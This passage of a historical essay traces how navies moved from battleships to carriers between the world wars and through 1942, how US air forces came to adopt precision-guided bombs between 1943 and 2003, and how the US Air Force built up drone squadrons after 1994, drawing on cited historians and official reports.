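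Captain Joseph Reeves, who had headed the tactics department at Newport, took command of the experimental carrier *Langley* in 1925 and looked for ways to get more aircraft into the air. His crew began pushing each aircraft forward to the bow after it landed, rather than taking it below, and raised a wire barrier to protect it from the next one. They then moved all the aircraft back to the stern for the next launch. This "deck park" let aircraft land faster and a ship carry more of them than its hangar could hold. The American *Yorktown*, which entered service in 1937, carried about 80 aircraft. The British *Illustrious* of 1940, with an armoured hangar and no deck park, had a planned complement of 36.

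In the fleet problem of 1929 the *Saratoga* surprised the defenders of the Panama Canal with a mock air raid, and in 1932 carrier aircraft made a mock attack on Pearl Harbor. Jones (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, writes that the official reports focused on operational shortcomings and contained little about what such raids meant for strategy. As late as 1939 King, by then one of the navy's leading aviators, advised against using carriers for sustained strikes. The navy had little practice in using several carriers together. For much of the period it had only two large ones, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, which the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had allowed it to convert from battlecruisers. Trent Hone (2009), in *U.S. Navy Surface Battle Doctrine and Victory in the Pacific*, notes that they usually fought on opposite sides in the exercises. But van Tol is puzzled that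 the Naval War College in Newport did not game multi-carrier operations in the 1930s either, since war games did not require actual ships and Reeves commanded the fleet by the middle of the decade.

### Buying aircraft in small batches

Aircraft improved so quickly between the wars that any model bought for the whole navy would soon have been out of date. Hollenbeck, drawing on Andrew Krepinevich's *The Origins of Victory*, writes that the navy therefore bought a small number of each type and bought often. This made training, maintenance and supply harder, but it meant that no single purchase mattered much.

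The bureau funded the development of more powerful engines and invited manufacturers to design aircraft around them. It held competitions for dive-bombers in 1934, 1938 and 1941, and for torpedo aircraft in 1934 and 1939. The Devastator, which won the 1934 torpedo aircraft competition, could fly 700 miles with a thousand-pound torpedo, while the Avenger, which won in 1939, could fly 1,200 miles with 1,600 pounds. In 1937 the General Board advised against building up a large stock of carrier aircraft because they would soon be obsolete.

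The Devastator shows why this was a sensible policy. By the Battle of Midway in June 1942 it was too slow to survive, and only six of the 41 that American carriers launched there came back. But the navy had bought only 130 of them, and the Avenger was already reaching the fleet. Because the bureau held regular competitions, it also had good designs ready when money stopped being scarce. The navy had 972 combat aircraft in 1937, 1,774 in 1941 and 29,125 in 1945.

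### Britain's naval aircraft under the air force

Britain led the world in carriers during the First World War. On 1 April 1918 the government merged the navy's air service, with about 55,000 people, and the army's flying corps into the new Royal Air Force (RAF). The Royal Navy kept its carriers, but the RAF owned the aircraft on them. The government decided in 1937 to return the aircraft to the navy, and the handover took until May 1939.

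Van Tol sees the loss of people as the most damaging effect. The officers who had experimented with carrier strikes moved as a group to the RAF, which promoted believers in strategic bombing, the bombing of an enemy's cities and industry. The Royal Navy therefore had no admirals like Moffett or Reeves, and its ambitious officers had better routes to the top than flying.

The RAF also resisted any increase in the number of aircraft that carriers could hold, because each one assigned to a ship left one fewer for its own squadrons. When the Royal Navy wanted something different, it had to ask an often hostile Air Ministry, whereas Moffett could bypass his opponents by appealing to Congress and the newspapers.

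Besides RAF control, the navy was handicapped by a shortage of money, which The Naval Review mentions in discussing a book by Norman Friedman on British carriers. The navy could not afford to replace carriers it had built before anyone knew what sustained flying from a ship required, and van Tol argues that it learned "the wrong lessons from the wrong ships". The officers who remained were interested in aircraft, but they were clear that aircraft were for finding the enemy fleet, slowing it down and spotting for the guns. They had no equivalent of Newport where somebody might have tested that idea.

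Geography complicates the comparison with the other two navies. Japan and the United States both expected to fight across the Pacific, far from most airfields, while British ships would spend much of a European war within reach of land-based aircraft. The *Illustrious* therefore had more armour than an American carrier but room for fewer aircraft.

There is some evidence that having its own aircraft in itself helped the Royal Navy develop new ideas about flying. After the navy regained its aircraft, British officers worked out how to use radar to direct carrier fighters against Italian bombers. American observers took the method home, and Halsey's staff tested it aboard the *Yorktown* in the summer of 1941. After the war, Britain produced the angled flight deck, the steam catapult and the mirror landing aid, which together made jets practical on carriers.

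The Royal Navy could not make up for the lost years in aircraft and pilots. By November 1944 an American scheme was training 44 percent of the pilots the navy needed. In one of the British carrier raids on oil installations on Sumatra in January 1945, only 12 of the 124 aircraft were British-built.

### Japan's massed carriers

Japan's navy kept its own aircraft, as the American navy did. Kowner, in *Passing the Baton*, credits it with the first air attack from the sea, on the German base at Qingdao in September 1914, and with the *Hōshō*, the first ship designed and built as a carrier to enter service. The navy also had long-range land-based bombers, and it tolerated many training accidents for the sake of realism.

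For most of the interwar period Japan, too, used its carriers in ones and twos. During 1941 Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the fleet commander, put all six large carriers into a single force. Osprey Publishing's *The 1941 Pacific Fleet and Naval Aviation* attributes this to Pearl Harbor having too many targets for two or three carriers. It also gives a rule of thumb from the later fighting that two carriers did no better together than apart, but three together were worth about five operating separately. The worked example above would also show a gain from grouping carriers, but a smaller one.

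Japan massed its carriers without giving up on battleships. In December 1941 its navy was just putting into service the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, and had a second ship of the class nearly ready.

### The three navies on the eve of war

| Navy | Battleships | Carriers | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, September 1939 | 15, including three battlecruisers | 7 | About 230 front-line aircraft in the Fleet Air Arm |
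| United States, late 1941 | 17 | 7 | 1,774 combat aircraft, on ships and ashore |
| Japan, December 1941 | 10 | 6 large, plus several small | About 400 on the six large carriers |

The aircraft totals measure different things, and the American total is by far the broadest. Britain had as many carriers as the United States but only a small fraction as many aircraft, partly because British carriers held fewer and partly because the RAF had other priorities.

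### What combat changed, 1940–1942

Early in the war there was evidence both for and against the carrier. In June 1940 two German battleships caught the British carrier *Glorious* off Norway and sank it with gunfire, the fate that sceptics had predicted for carriers. In November, 21 slow British biplanes flew from the *Illustrious* to the Italian base at Taranto and put three battleships out of action for the loss of two aircraft. In May 1941 a torpedo from another British biplane jammed the rudder of the *Bismarck*, and battleships then caught and battered the German ship, so the carrier was still in a supporting role.

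On 7 December 1941 about 350 aircraft from Japan's six carriers sank or damaged all eight American battleships at Pearl Harbor. Three days later land-based Japanese naval bombers sank the battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse* off Malaya. Both ships were under way and firing back, so surprise in harbour could not explain their loss.

In May 1942, two fleets fought a battle in the Coral Sea without coming within sight of each other. At Midway a month later, American dive-bombers sank four of the six carriers that had attacked Pearl Harbor. Wildenberg (2005), in *Midway*, credits better American doctrine, while Jones emphasises luck and poor coordination between squadrons. These explanations can both be right. American doctrine was to find the enemy's carriers and hit them first, which the Americans did, but it gave them little help in getting squadrons from three ships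 to arrive together. The Devastator torpedo bombers attacked alone and unprotected, and the dive-bombers that won the battle arrived soon afterwards, partly by chance.

The fighting around Guadalcanal later that year exposed more faults. American carriers operated singly or in loose pairs with no common methods, and by the end of October the navy had lost four of its seven prewar carriers. Rear Admiral Osborne Hardison, who had captained the damaged *Enterprise*, wrote that "what is urgently needed is a sound doctrine". The Pacific Fleet issued one in mid-1943, a manual called PAC 10, which let ships that had never trained together fight in the same group. By early 1944 Task Force 58 under Vice Admiral Marc Mitscher had several groups of carriers, each ringed by escorts, and used radar to guide its fighters. Its aircraft attacked continuously instead of in a single pulse. The limit that Newport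 had found in the early 1920s no longer applied to a fleet with so many carriers.

Japan began the war with better carrier aircraft and more experienced pilots, and Jones blames its decline on a navy that trained replacements too slowly and did not learn from its losses. American industry also deserves much of the credit for the reversal. By the end of the war it had delivered 17 large new carriers, eight light carriers and 77 escort carriers, far more than Japan could have built even if its navy had learned from its losses.

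### Battleship orders and the battleship's later work

In 1940 the US Navy ordered five battleships of the *Montana* class, larger than any it had built, but it never laid any of them down. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Montana Class* dates the suspension to May 1942 and attributes it to the urgent need for carriers, landing craft and anti-submarine ships. History of War's *Montana Class Battleships* puts it in April, at the president's direction, because steel seemed to be running short. The two reasons are compatible, since steel was short because other ships needed it more. The navy cancelled the class in July 1943, when, according to its historians, it was clear that the battleship no longer dominated sea power. It also left the last two ships of the smaller *Iowa* class unfinished. Japan converted the third *Yamato*-class battleship into a carrier after Midway and scrapped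 the fourth on the slipway, and Britain abandoned its *Lion* class.

The American navy found other uses for its existing battleships. Carriers were vulnerable to enemy surface ships, especially at night, and needed as many anti-aircraft guns around them as possible. The navy distributed ten new battleships, which were fast enough to keep up, among the carrier groups. Trent Hone points out that this broke its decades-old rule of keeping the battleships together. The older ones were too slow to escort carriers, so they mostly bombarded beaches before landings. A few battleships also fought the kind of gun battle their crews had trained for. In November 1942 the *Washington* sank a Japanese battleship off Guadalcanal, and in October 1944 six old battleships, five of them survivors of Pearl Harbor, destroyed a Japanese force in the Surigao Strait.

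The battleships were useful but expensive. Rountree (2023), in *The Final Countdown?*, argues that the fleet succeeded because it used battleships and carriers together. *Battleship Paid Dividends* (1946), a U.S. Naval Institute article sympathetic to the battleship, estimates that the ten fast battleships cost about $1 billion and concedes that the battleship "was not the weapon of decision". The navy brought the *Iowa* class back for several later wars, but in a supporting role, and retired the last of the ships in the early 1990s.

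### Whether Pearl Harbor forced the change

In the popular account, the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor helped the US Navy by freeing it from a dead weight "at a single stroke", as American Heritage puts it. *Rethinking the Technological Story of the Pacific Theater* (The Diplomat, 2020) questions this long-standing account of a sudden reversal.

The shipbuilding record is the best evidence that the US Navy was already shifting toward carriers before Pearl Harbor. According to Osprey Publishing, the navy had 13 big *Essex*-class carriers on order before the attack, all but two of them since 1940, and these ships won the later campaigns. None could be ready before 1943, which is why the Pacific Fleet of 1941 still looked like a battleship fleet. Several of its old battleships were near the end of their service, and the *Oklahoma*, which the Japanese sank, was due to retire the following spring.

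Osprey Publishing goes too far, though, in saying that by 1941 the navy was betting far more heavily on carriers. The laws that set the size of the fleet show a more cautious policy. In 1938, Congress allowed 630,000 tons of battleships and 175,000 tons of carriers (GovInfo, 1938). The Naval Expansion Act of 14 June 1940 raised the carrier limit to 254,500 tons, and the Naval Expansion Act of 19 July 1940 added another 200,000 tons of carriers but also 385,000 tons of battleships. Over two years the carrier allowance grew 2.6 times and the battleship allowance 1.6 times, but battleships still had more than twice the tonnage. The navy was adding carriers without yet cutting battleships to make room for them.

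The US Navy did not simply replace battleships with carriers after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Thomas Hone (2013), in *Replacing Battleships with Aircraft Carriers in the Pacific in World War II*, calls it a myth that existing doctrine made such a substitution possible, and the losses around Guadalcanal support his view.

By the middle of 1942 the navy had seven old battleships on the American west coast, some of them repaired after Pearl Harbor. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, left them there when he sent his carriers to Midway. They were too slow to keep up with the carriers and burned fuel that the fleet could not spare. They would have had the same problems if the Japanese had missed every battleship at Pearl Harbor. The attack therefore probably brought the change forward by a year or two, mainly by ending the argument. A steel shortage in 1942 then forced the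 navy to choose which ships to build, a choice the 1940 laws had avoided. That December, an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1942) stated that the battleship's role in winning battles like Jutland had "practically vanished".

### Aviators and surface officers after the change

The battleship lost its main task, its future orders and eventually its place in the fleet, so the carrier replaced it as a weapon. Surface officers fared much better than their ships, because carriers needed escorts and the wartime navy built hundreds of cruisers and destroyers for these officers to command. Raymond Spruance, who led one of the two carrier forces at Midway and later the fleet that included Task Force 58, was not an aviator, and Nimitz was a submariner.

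Aviators gained some of the highest posts, but not all of them. King commanded the Atlantic Fleet in 1941 and the entire navy from 1942. The navy later ordered that fleet and task force commanders who were not aviators should have an aviator as chief of staff, and that aviators in those commands should have a non-aviator. Mitscher, one of the navy's earliest pilots, got a destroyer officer, Arleigh Burke, as his chief of staff and at first resented it.

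It also helped that the new fleet resembled the old one in some respects. Trent Hone finds that its basic tactical principles, such as concentrating force and attacking with every type of ship and aircraft at once, survived from the battleship era. Rubel (2015) adds in *Connecting the Dots* that the navy's offensive power still lay in a small number of large, expensive ships. An admiral who had spent a career preparing to command such a fleet could still do so, with a carrier at the centre.

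## Precision-guided munitions on existing aircraft, 1943–2003

Guided bombs required much less of an air force than carriers required of a navy, which had to build ships, train deck crews and decide who would command them. An air force could hang the bombs under aircraft it already owned, and the pilots who dropped them already had squadrons and careers. By 2003 two guided bombs could do work that had once taken thousands of unguided ones, and much the same squadrons were dropping them.

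In *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (2007), Barry Watts, a former Pentagon analyst who flew F-4 fighters in Vietnam, dates the first successes of guided munitions to 1943. That September, fifteen German bombers attacked the Italian fleet, which had just left port under the terms of Italy's surrender. Each aircraft carried one Fritz X, a heavy glide bomb that a crewman steered by radio while watching it fall, and two of these bombs sank the battleship *Roma*. American patrol aircraft were already dropping a torpedo that homed in on the sound of submarines and eventually sank 37 of them.

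These weapons were too few to affect the outcome of the war. Bomber forces made up for poor aim with quantity. On 3 February 1945, more than 930 American B-17s attacked a single district of Berlin.

### How laser and satellite guidance work

A laser-guided bomb steers towards a spot of light. Someone in an aircraft or on the ground points a pulsed infrared laser at the target, which scatters the light back into the sky. A detector in the bomb's nose has four quadrants. If more light falls on one quadrant than on the others, the bomb is off course, and its fins move to correct the error.

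A laser-guided bomb has no engine, so the pilot has to release it inside a cone above the target, where its detector can pick up the laser spot and its fins can still correct the path. For the first American model, this cone was about 6,000 feet wide at a height of 12,000 feet. The laser also had to stay on the target until the bomb landed, which took about 30 seconds. In 1968 a second F-4 kept it there by circling the target in a steady bank, which made the aircraft an easy target for gunners. Cloud, smoke or haze could hide the spot.

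Satellite-guided bombs work at night and through cloud because no one has to see the target. The main American version is the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), which was first used in combat in 1999. Before release, the crew loads the target's coordinates into the bomb. Sensors in the tail measure the bomb's movements to estimate its position. This estimate drifts, so a receiver corrects it with signals from at least four Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites. The delay in each signal gives the distance to that satellite. Three distances fix a position, and the fourth corrects the bomb's clock. A computer compares the position with the target's coordinates and moves the tail fins to steer the bomb. The bomb flies to the coordinates even if they are wrong or the target has moved.

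The Paveway and JDAM are both kits that fit ordinary bombs. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Getting Closer* describes the Paveway, the standard laser-guided bomb of the Vietnam War, as a conventional 2,000-pound bomb with a guidance system attached. Its users also needed a laser, either on a second aircraft or in a pod under the wing. JDAM needs only a way to pass the coordinates from the aircraft to the bomb. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) lists the first JDAM drop by the F-14D, a naval fighter that crews had modified for the purpose while at sea.

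### The Thanh Hoa bridge, 1965–1972

The Thanh Hoa bridge carried most of the supplies moving south from Hanoi. It was 540 feet long and 56 feet wide, with a massive concrete pier in the middle of the river. American aircraft first attacked it on 3 April 1965 but failed to bring it down. The next day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, 46 F-105s dropped some 300 bombs on it and also failed.

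Watts counts about 870 sorties (flights by single aircraft) against the bridge before President Lyndon Johnson halted the bombing of that part of the country in 1968. The magazine gives 871, and the Air Force's Air University gives 873. The United States lost 11 aircraft in the raids, which never brought down a span.

American aircraft returned in 1972. On 27 April cloud prevented the use of laser-guided bombs, but five television-guided bombs closed the bridge without dropping a span. On 13 May, 14 F-4s attacked with 24 laser-guided bombs and 48 small unguided ones and knocked the western span off its support. The Air University page dates the successful strike to April, perhaps by merging the two raids. Trains could not cross again that year, but the North Vietnamese soon had trucks moving and the Americans had to attack again.

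The comparison of 870 sorties with 14 exaggerates the effect of guidance alone. The raids of the 1960s relied largely on 750-pound bombs and a missile with a 250-pound warhead, which damaged the bridge but could not break it. The guided bombs of 1972 weighed 2,000 or 3,000 pounds, so each hit did more damage, in addition to more of the bombs hitting.

### How many bombs a small target needs

A calculation separates the effect of accuracy from that of the bomb's weight. The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point inside which half the bombs land. Let R be the distance within which a bomb destroys the target. If the misses follow a bell curve and scatter equally in every direction, the chance p that one bomb lands close enough is:

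p = 1 − 0.5^(R²/CEP²)

The number of bombs n that gives a chance P of at least one such hit is:

n = log(1 − P) ÷ log(1 − p)

Suppose a 2,000-pound bomb must land within 20 feet of a target to destroy it, the upper end of the range Watts gives for most targets, and the attacker wants a 90 percent chance of success.

- **Unguided bombs, CEP 500 feet.** F-105 pilots achieved this accuracy in dive attacks on heavily defended targets near Hanoi between 1965 and 1968. Here p is about 0.0011, so the attack needs 2,077 bombs.
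- **Laser-guided bombs, CEP 10 feet.** In 1969 the bombs that guided properly missed by 9.6 feet on average, but 15 percent failed to guide. Allowing for those failures, p is about 0.80, and two bombs are enough.

If each aircraft carries two bombs, the first attack takes 1,039 sorties and the second takes one. When the CEP is much larger than R, halving it cuts the number of bombs needed by three-quarters.

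The formula assumes that every crew aims at the right point, that no aircraft is lost on the way and that misses are independent. Real misses often share a cause. An unexpected wind pushes a whole load of unguided bombs to the same side, and a cloud or a wrong set of coordinates can defeat every guided bomb in a raid. The true numbers are therefore usually higher, but these errors would have to be enormous to close a thousand-to-one gap.

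The US Army Air Corps's 1939 training manual used the same reasoning. Its charts showed commanders how many bombs they needed for at least one hit. Dropping that many usually took a large formation of bombers, which gave air forces a reason to keep many of them.

### Why acceptance took until 1991

The new bombs worked from the start. In a year of fighting from February 1972, the Air Force used nearly 10,500 of them and scored more than 5,100 direct hits, according to *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts, 2013). But they made up at most a third of one percent of the tonnage American aircraft dropped in the whole war, and the Air Force treated them as specialist weapons for most of the next two decades.

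Some of the reasons were sound. General John Vogt had built his 1972 campaign around only six laser pods that let a single aircraft guide its own bombs. He later commanded the American air forces in Europe, and in 1975 he told an interviewer that lasers were not a solution there because the region was dark or under bad weather for most of the year. A guidance kit that did not need clear air would have met his objection. The Air Force and the Navy both tested such kits successfully in the late 1980s but did little with them until after the Gulf War.

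Many officers also believed that the new F-16 fighter made guided bombs unnecessary. Its computer showed the pilot where an unguided bomb would land, and results on practice ranges were excellent, but this accuracy depended on flying low. Watts calculated that an aiming error that makes a bomb miss by 25 feet when released at 3,500 feet makes it miss by 127 feet from 18,000 feet, a common release height over Iraq in 1991.

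Watts also suspects that pride was involved, since a pilot's standing in a fighter squadron depended largely on skill at dive-bombing, which the new weapon made less valuable. This inference fits Horowitz's theory, in which a threat to an elite's status delays adoption. Money cannot explain the delay, because these were among the cheapest guided weapons available. The theory based on Christensen's work explains the delay less well than Horowitz's does. Bomber pilots prized accuracy, so a more accurate bomb should have been a sustaining innovation that the service adopted quickly.

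Other parts of the armed forces adopted guided weapons at different speeds, which Watts attributes to differences in their targets. American submariners took up homing torpedoes in the 1940s because an unguided torpedo had little chance of hitting a submarine that could turn, dive and run. Fighter pilots stuck with air-to-air missiles despite dismal results in Vietnam. Tank crews still rely on the gun, because a shell covers two or three kilometres before the enemy tank can get out of the way. Bomber pilots attacking fixed targets could always drop more bombs, so habit could determine whether they adopted guided ones.

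The artillery also tried laser guidance, with the Copperhead shell. Existing 155 mm howitzers could fire it, but a forward observer had to point a laser at the target at the right moment. The army planned to buy 133,058 shells but stopped at 24,845 after the cost of each had risen several times over, so compatibility with an existing platform did not guarantee success.

### The guided share in four air wars

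| War | Guided share of American or coalition air munitions | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Kuwait, 1991 | Under 8% | About 17,000 guided and 210,000 unguided |
| Serbia, 1999 | About 30–35% | Published estimates vary |
| Afghanistan, 2001–02 | About 55–60% | 12,001 guided in the first 176 days |
| Iraq, 2003 | 68% | 19,948 guided and 9,251 unguided |

The counts differ mainly in what they include. The 2003 total comes from an Air Force report, whose compilers called it an initial count, and it includes British weapons, cruise missiles and helicopter-fired Hellfire missiles. Government Executive's *Air force assesses impact of Iraq campaign* (2003) repeats the 68 percent but wrongly describes all these weapons as laser- or satellite-guided, which several of the missile types were not. Leaving out the American missiles lowers the share to about 65 percent, and Watts, who also excludes the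 Hellfires, says only that it was over 60 percent. The U.S. Air Force's *2003*, a page by the service's historians, calls the Iraq war's 68 percent "similar" to the share in Afghanistan, which most estimates put somewhat lower. No source disputes that the guided share rose.

In 1991 two US Air Force officers, David Deptula and John Warden, pushed to make guided bombs the core of the air campaign, while most of the Air Force still expected unguided bombs to do the bulk of the damage. By then more than a hundred American strike aircraft could find targets and guide their own bombs. CNA, a research centre that works for the US Navy, calculated that 60 percent of laser-guided bombs aimed at bridges hit them, compared with fewer than one in 14 unguided bombs.

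The F-117, an aircraft that radar could barely detect, became the symbol of the campaign. According to the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), an official study directed by the political scientist Eliot Cohen, nearly 80 percent of its roughly 2,000 bombs hit their aim points. Congress's audit office, the GAO, argued in 1997 that the rate might have been as low as 55 percent, because some hits lacked good evidence. The auditors also rejected the slogan "one target, one bomb", since the coalition had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target it destroyed. Many targets had several aim points, and pilots often attacked again because they could not tell whether the first strike had worked. Even at 55 percent, the F-117 was far more accurate than any aircraft with unguided bombs.

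The Air Force committed to guided weapons after this war. The Navy took longer, partly because carriers have limited room for bombs. In the first months in Afghanistan, about half of the laser-guided bombs that Navy aircraft dropped on air defence targets missed, because of little training and a poor laser pod. In the opening strikes on Baghdad on 21 March 2003, the coalition used only guided munitions, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Shock air forces hit Iraq*.

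### What changed in the air force and what stayed the same

After 1991 planners began to ask how many targets each aircraft could hit, where they had long asked how many aircraft each target needed. In 1999 B-2 bombers flew 46 effective sorties over Serbia and dropped 656 satellite-guided bombs, more than 80 percent of which hit. On one pass a single B-2 hit eight points on a military base with eight bombs.

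Old bombers gained the most. In 1991 B-52s, a type that had entered service in the 1950s, flew 1,624 missions and dropped 72,000 bombs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. With JDAM, the B-52 could hit individual targets from high above the battlefield. Graham Warwick wrote in FlightGlobal that JDAM had made the B-52 a powerful precision weapon at what should have been the end of its career. By 2001 practically every American combat aircraft could carry JDAM, according to Tirpak's *Precision* (2003).

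Guided bombs therefore replaced unguided ones as the main weapon of air attack, and the Air Force absorbed them without creating a new branch. Fighter and bomber squadrons kept their tasks, and specialists in guided weapons had no separate route to senior command. From 1982 to 2008 every chief of staff of the Air Force was a fighter pilot. One of them, Michael Moseley, had commanded the air campaign of 2003. Rosen's theory predicts this outcome for a weapon without its own promotion path.

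Spending followed the same pattern. Watts recounts that after Vietnam, Air Force leaders preferred buying new aircraft to new munitions. The planned purchase of nearly 200,000 JDAM kits was to cost about $5 billion, less than a tenth of the cost of the F-22 fighter programme. The end of the Cold War explains the Air Force's loss of many fighter squadrons in the 1990s better than the new bombs do, though guidance may have made the cuts easier to accept, since fewer aircraft could now hit as many targets.

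### Missiles that could do without the pilot

Cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft, and ballistic missiles, which rockets launch on a high arc, can reach distant targets without a crew. They were a real alternative to the bomber, and air forces were much warier of them.

Ballistic missiles came closest to replacing the bomber. In the early 1950s the US Air Force concentrated on bombers, and civilian officials and scientists pressed it to speed up work on long-range missiles. From 1954 a separate organisation under General Bernard Schriever built them. By 1967 the United States had more than a thousand land-based intercontinental missiles. President John F. Kennedy had already cut the planned B-70 bomber programme to a few prototypes, partly because of these missiles. The bomber force lost its monopoly on long-range nuclear attack and many of its units, but the Air Force lost little,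 because its bomber command also ran the missiles. Missile crews became a separate career field with less prestige, and no missile officer has led the service.

The adoption of cruise missiles depended more on a politician's decision than on enthusiasm among pilots. The Air Force's bomber command resisted the air-launched cruise missile until June 1977, when President Jimmy Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber. His defence secretary, Harold Brown, had judged that B-52s with cruise missiles would be as capable as a force of B-1s, which would cost about 40 percent more. This fits Posen's account of civilian intervention, although the motive was to save money, not fear of defeat. The missile then kept the B-52 in service, because it let the old bomber attack without flying through Soviet defences. The Navy put its Tomahawk cruise missiles on ships and submarines, and Watts doubts that Navy carrier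 pilots would have wanted a version for their own aircraft.

In the four wars from 1991 to 2003, American forces fired about 1,630 long-range cruise missiles, only 3 percent of the guided munitions they used. They mostly aimed them at fixed, well-defended targets, and in 1991 they timed over 80 percent of the Tomahawks to arrive by day, when the F-117s were not flying. Cost was the main limit, since a Tomahawk cost about $2 million, roughly 75 times as much as a complete JDAM. Watts calculates that firing 250 Tomahawks a day for a month would cost $14.8 billion, compared with $244 million for JDAMs. In 2007 he considered cheap accuracy at long range an unsolved problem, years before cheap drones became guided weapons.

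Cruise missiles did replace crewed aircraft in some limited raids. In August 1998 the United States struck targets in Sudan and Afghanistan with 79 Tomahawks and no crewed aircraft. A president could now order this kind of raid without risking a pilot's capture.

Air Force leaders were similarly cautious about weapons that could choose their own targets. From 1998 the Pentagon's research agency and the Air Force developed a small missile to search an area and recognise targets by itself. Air Force leaders insisted on adding a radio link so that a person could watch and intervene.

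### Whether this was a revolution

The claim that guided weapons had started a "revolution in military affairs" began in the Soviet Union. By the early 1980s Soviet theorists expected accurate weapons, long-range sensors and automated command to combine into a "reconnaissance-strike complex" that could find and destroy targets almost at once. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov wrote that such conventional weapons would approach the effect of weapons of mass destruction.

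Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's office for long-term strategic comparison, had his assistant Andrew Krepinevich examine the idea. Krepinevich's 1992 assessment compared the change under way to the rise of armoured warfare and carrier aviation between the world wars. It likened the Gulf War to Cambrai in 1917, where the British first used tanks on a large scale, implying that the greater changes were still to come. Marshall expected new methods and organisations to matter more than the technology. By that standard the evidence was thin, because American planners had changed their methods but the Air Force had kept its organisation.

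In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) challenged the main evidence for a revolution in warfare, the one-sided ground war of 1991, in which the coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000. The usual explanation was that advanced weapons had destroyed the Iraqi army, or its will to fight, from a distance. The main rival explanation was that the Iraqis were few, badly trained and demoralised. Biddle thought neither explanation was sufficient. Thousands of Iraqi armoured vehicles had survived the bombing, and some units of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, stood and fought at close range but still lost almost everything and destroyed very little.

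Biddle argued that skill and technology had multiplied each other's effects. Iraqi crews had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, which marked their positions without protecting them, and they had failed to post proper lookouts. American gunners with heat-sensing sights could exploit each mistake at long range. He tested this with computer simulations of the Battle of 73 Easting. Simulated American losses rose sharply when the Iraqis avoided their mistakes, and also when the Americans lost their technical advantages. If he is right, the same weapons would achieve much less against a competent army, and cutting training to pay for equipment would be a mistake.

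The simulations covered a single ground battle, so they reveal little about the bombing of bridges and bunkers, where guided weapons were indisputably more accurate. The 2003 war with Iraq did not settle the question either. Watts reads the quick defeat of Iraq's army as strong support for a revolution, since an army with old weapons had no chance in open battle against the new ones. But the Iraqis were no more skilful than in 1991, so Biddle's theory predicts the same result. A fair test required an opponent that was well trained or had guided weapons of its own, and as late as 2013 Watts noted that American forces had not yet fought an enemy with comparable long-range precision weapons.

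## Remotely piloted aircraft in the United States Air Force, 1994–2026

The Predator, a propeller-driven drone that first flew in July 1994, moved the pilot from the cockpit to a console on the ground, which guided bombs had not done. It was slow, fragile and at first unarmed, so it looked poor by the measures fighter pilots cared about. But it could watch one place for most of a day, which no fighter could do.

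The Pentagon started the Predator as a joint trial. General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, did not want the Army to own an aircraft of this size, and he formed a squadron for it in 1995. The defense secretary assigned the Predator to the Air Force the next year. In 2000 General John Jumper, a fighter pilot like Fogleman, told engineers to arm it. Armed Predators were firing missiles in Afghanistan by October 2001, although GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2017) dates the arming to 2002. The larger Reaper joined the Predator in 2007, and the Air Force retired the Predator in 2018.

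A crew near the runway overseas handles take-off and landing. A second crew in the United States flies the rest of the mission by satellite link, with an officer as pilot and an enlisted sensor operator working the cameras. The Air Force counts this work in combat lines, each of which is the capacity to keep an aircraft over a region almost around the clock. According to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), the Air Force flew 33 lines in 2008 and 60 in 2015.

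Sixty lines require roughly 525,000 flying hours a year. The average drone pilot flew 900 hours in fiscal year 2015, so the lines required nearly 600 pilots, not counting launch crews, instructors and staff officers. Fighter pilots averaged 200 hours, mostly in training.

### Gates and the demand for more patrols

Robert Gates became defense secretary in December 2006, when commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan were asking for far more drone surveillance than they received. In a speech at the Air Force's Air University in April 2008, he said that getting more surveillance to the wars had been "like pulling teeth". He recalled that in 1992, when he ran the CIA, the Air Force had refused to share the cost of a pilotless aircraft. In spring 2008 he set up a task force, outside the usual procedures, to find more surveillance aircraft quickly.

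In June 2008 Gates forced out the Air Force's civilian head, Michael Wynne, and its chief of staff, Michael Moseley. The official reason was the mishandling of nuclear weapons and components, but both men had also disagreed with him about drones and how many F-22 fighters to buy. Moseley's successor, Norton Schwartz, had flown transport and special operations aircraft. In 2010 the Air Force retired about 250 older fighters and moved some of their personnel to drone work.

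This seems to fit Posen's theory, since a civilian overrode a service during a war that was going badly. But the Air Force had reasonable objections. Its drone units had been surging since 2007, a year before the speech, and each extra line needed crews that took about a year to train. Officers also worried that the F-22 would matter more in a war against a stronger enemy.

Sickler, whose dissertation also covers armed drones, objects to theories that armed forces resist change until outsiders force it on them. The early history supports him, because Fogleman and Jumper took up the Predator and armed it well before Gates took office. Gates mainly affected how many the Air Force flew and how soon.

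### Who was allowed to fly

Until 2010 the Air Force let only pilots of crewed aircraft fly its drones. The Predator used ordinary runways and shared the sky with other aircraft, and Fogleman had seen the Army crash many of its own Hunter drones. Once the Predator carried missiles, the Air Force could also argue that an officer should be responsible for firing them.

Most of these pilots were on loan and expected to return to their cockpits. Commanders tended to send the ones they could most easily spare. In 2010 the Air Force created a separate career field, known by its code 18X, for officers who trained only on drones. They learned on a light aircraft and in simulators before moving to the Reaper. In December 2013 these specialists made up 249 of the Air Force's 1,366 drone pilots, and six years later they made up 1,127 of 1,768.

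GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019) reports that the requirement for drone pilots rose 76 percent between fiscal years 2013 and 2018, from 1,366 to 2,404, while the requirement for fighter pilots barely changed, from 3,976 to 3,951. The starting figure for drone pilots is doubtful, because it equals the number serving in December 2013, when the Air Force had filled only about 85 percent of the posts. If the requirement was nearer 1,600, it grew by about half. Either way, drones did not displace fighter pilots in these years. The Air Force had added something close to a new branch, with its own training and squadrons, and the fighter force's main loss in the process was the cuts of 2010.

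### Promotion

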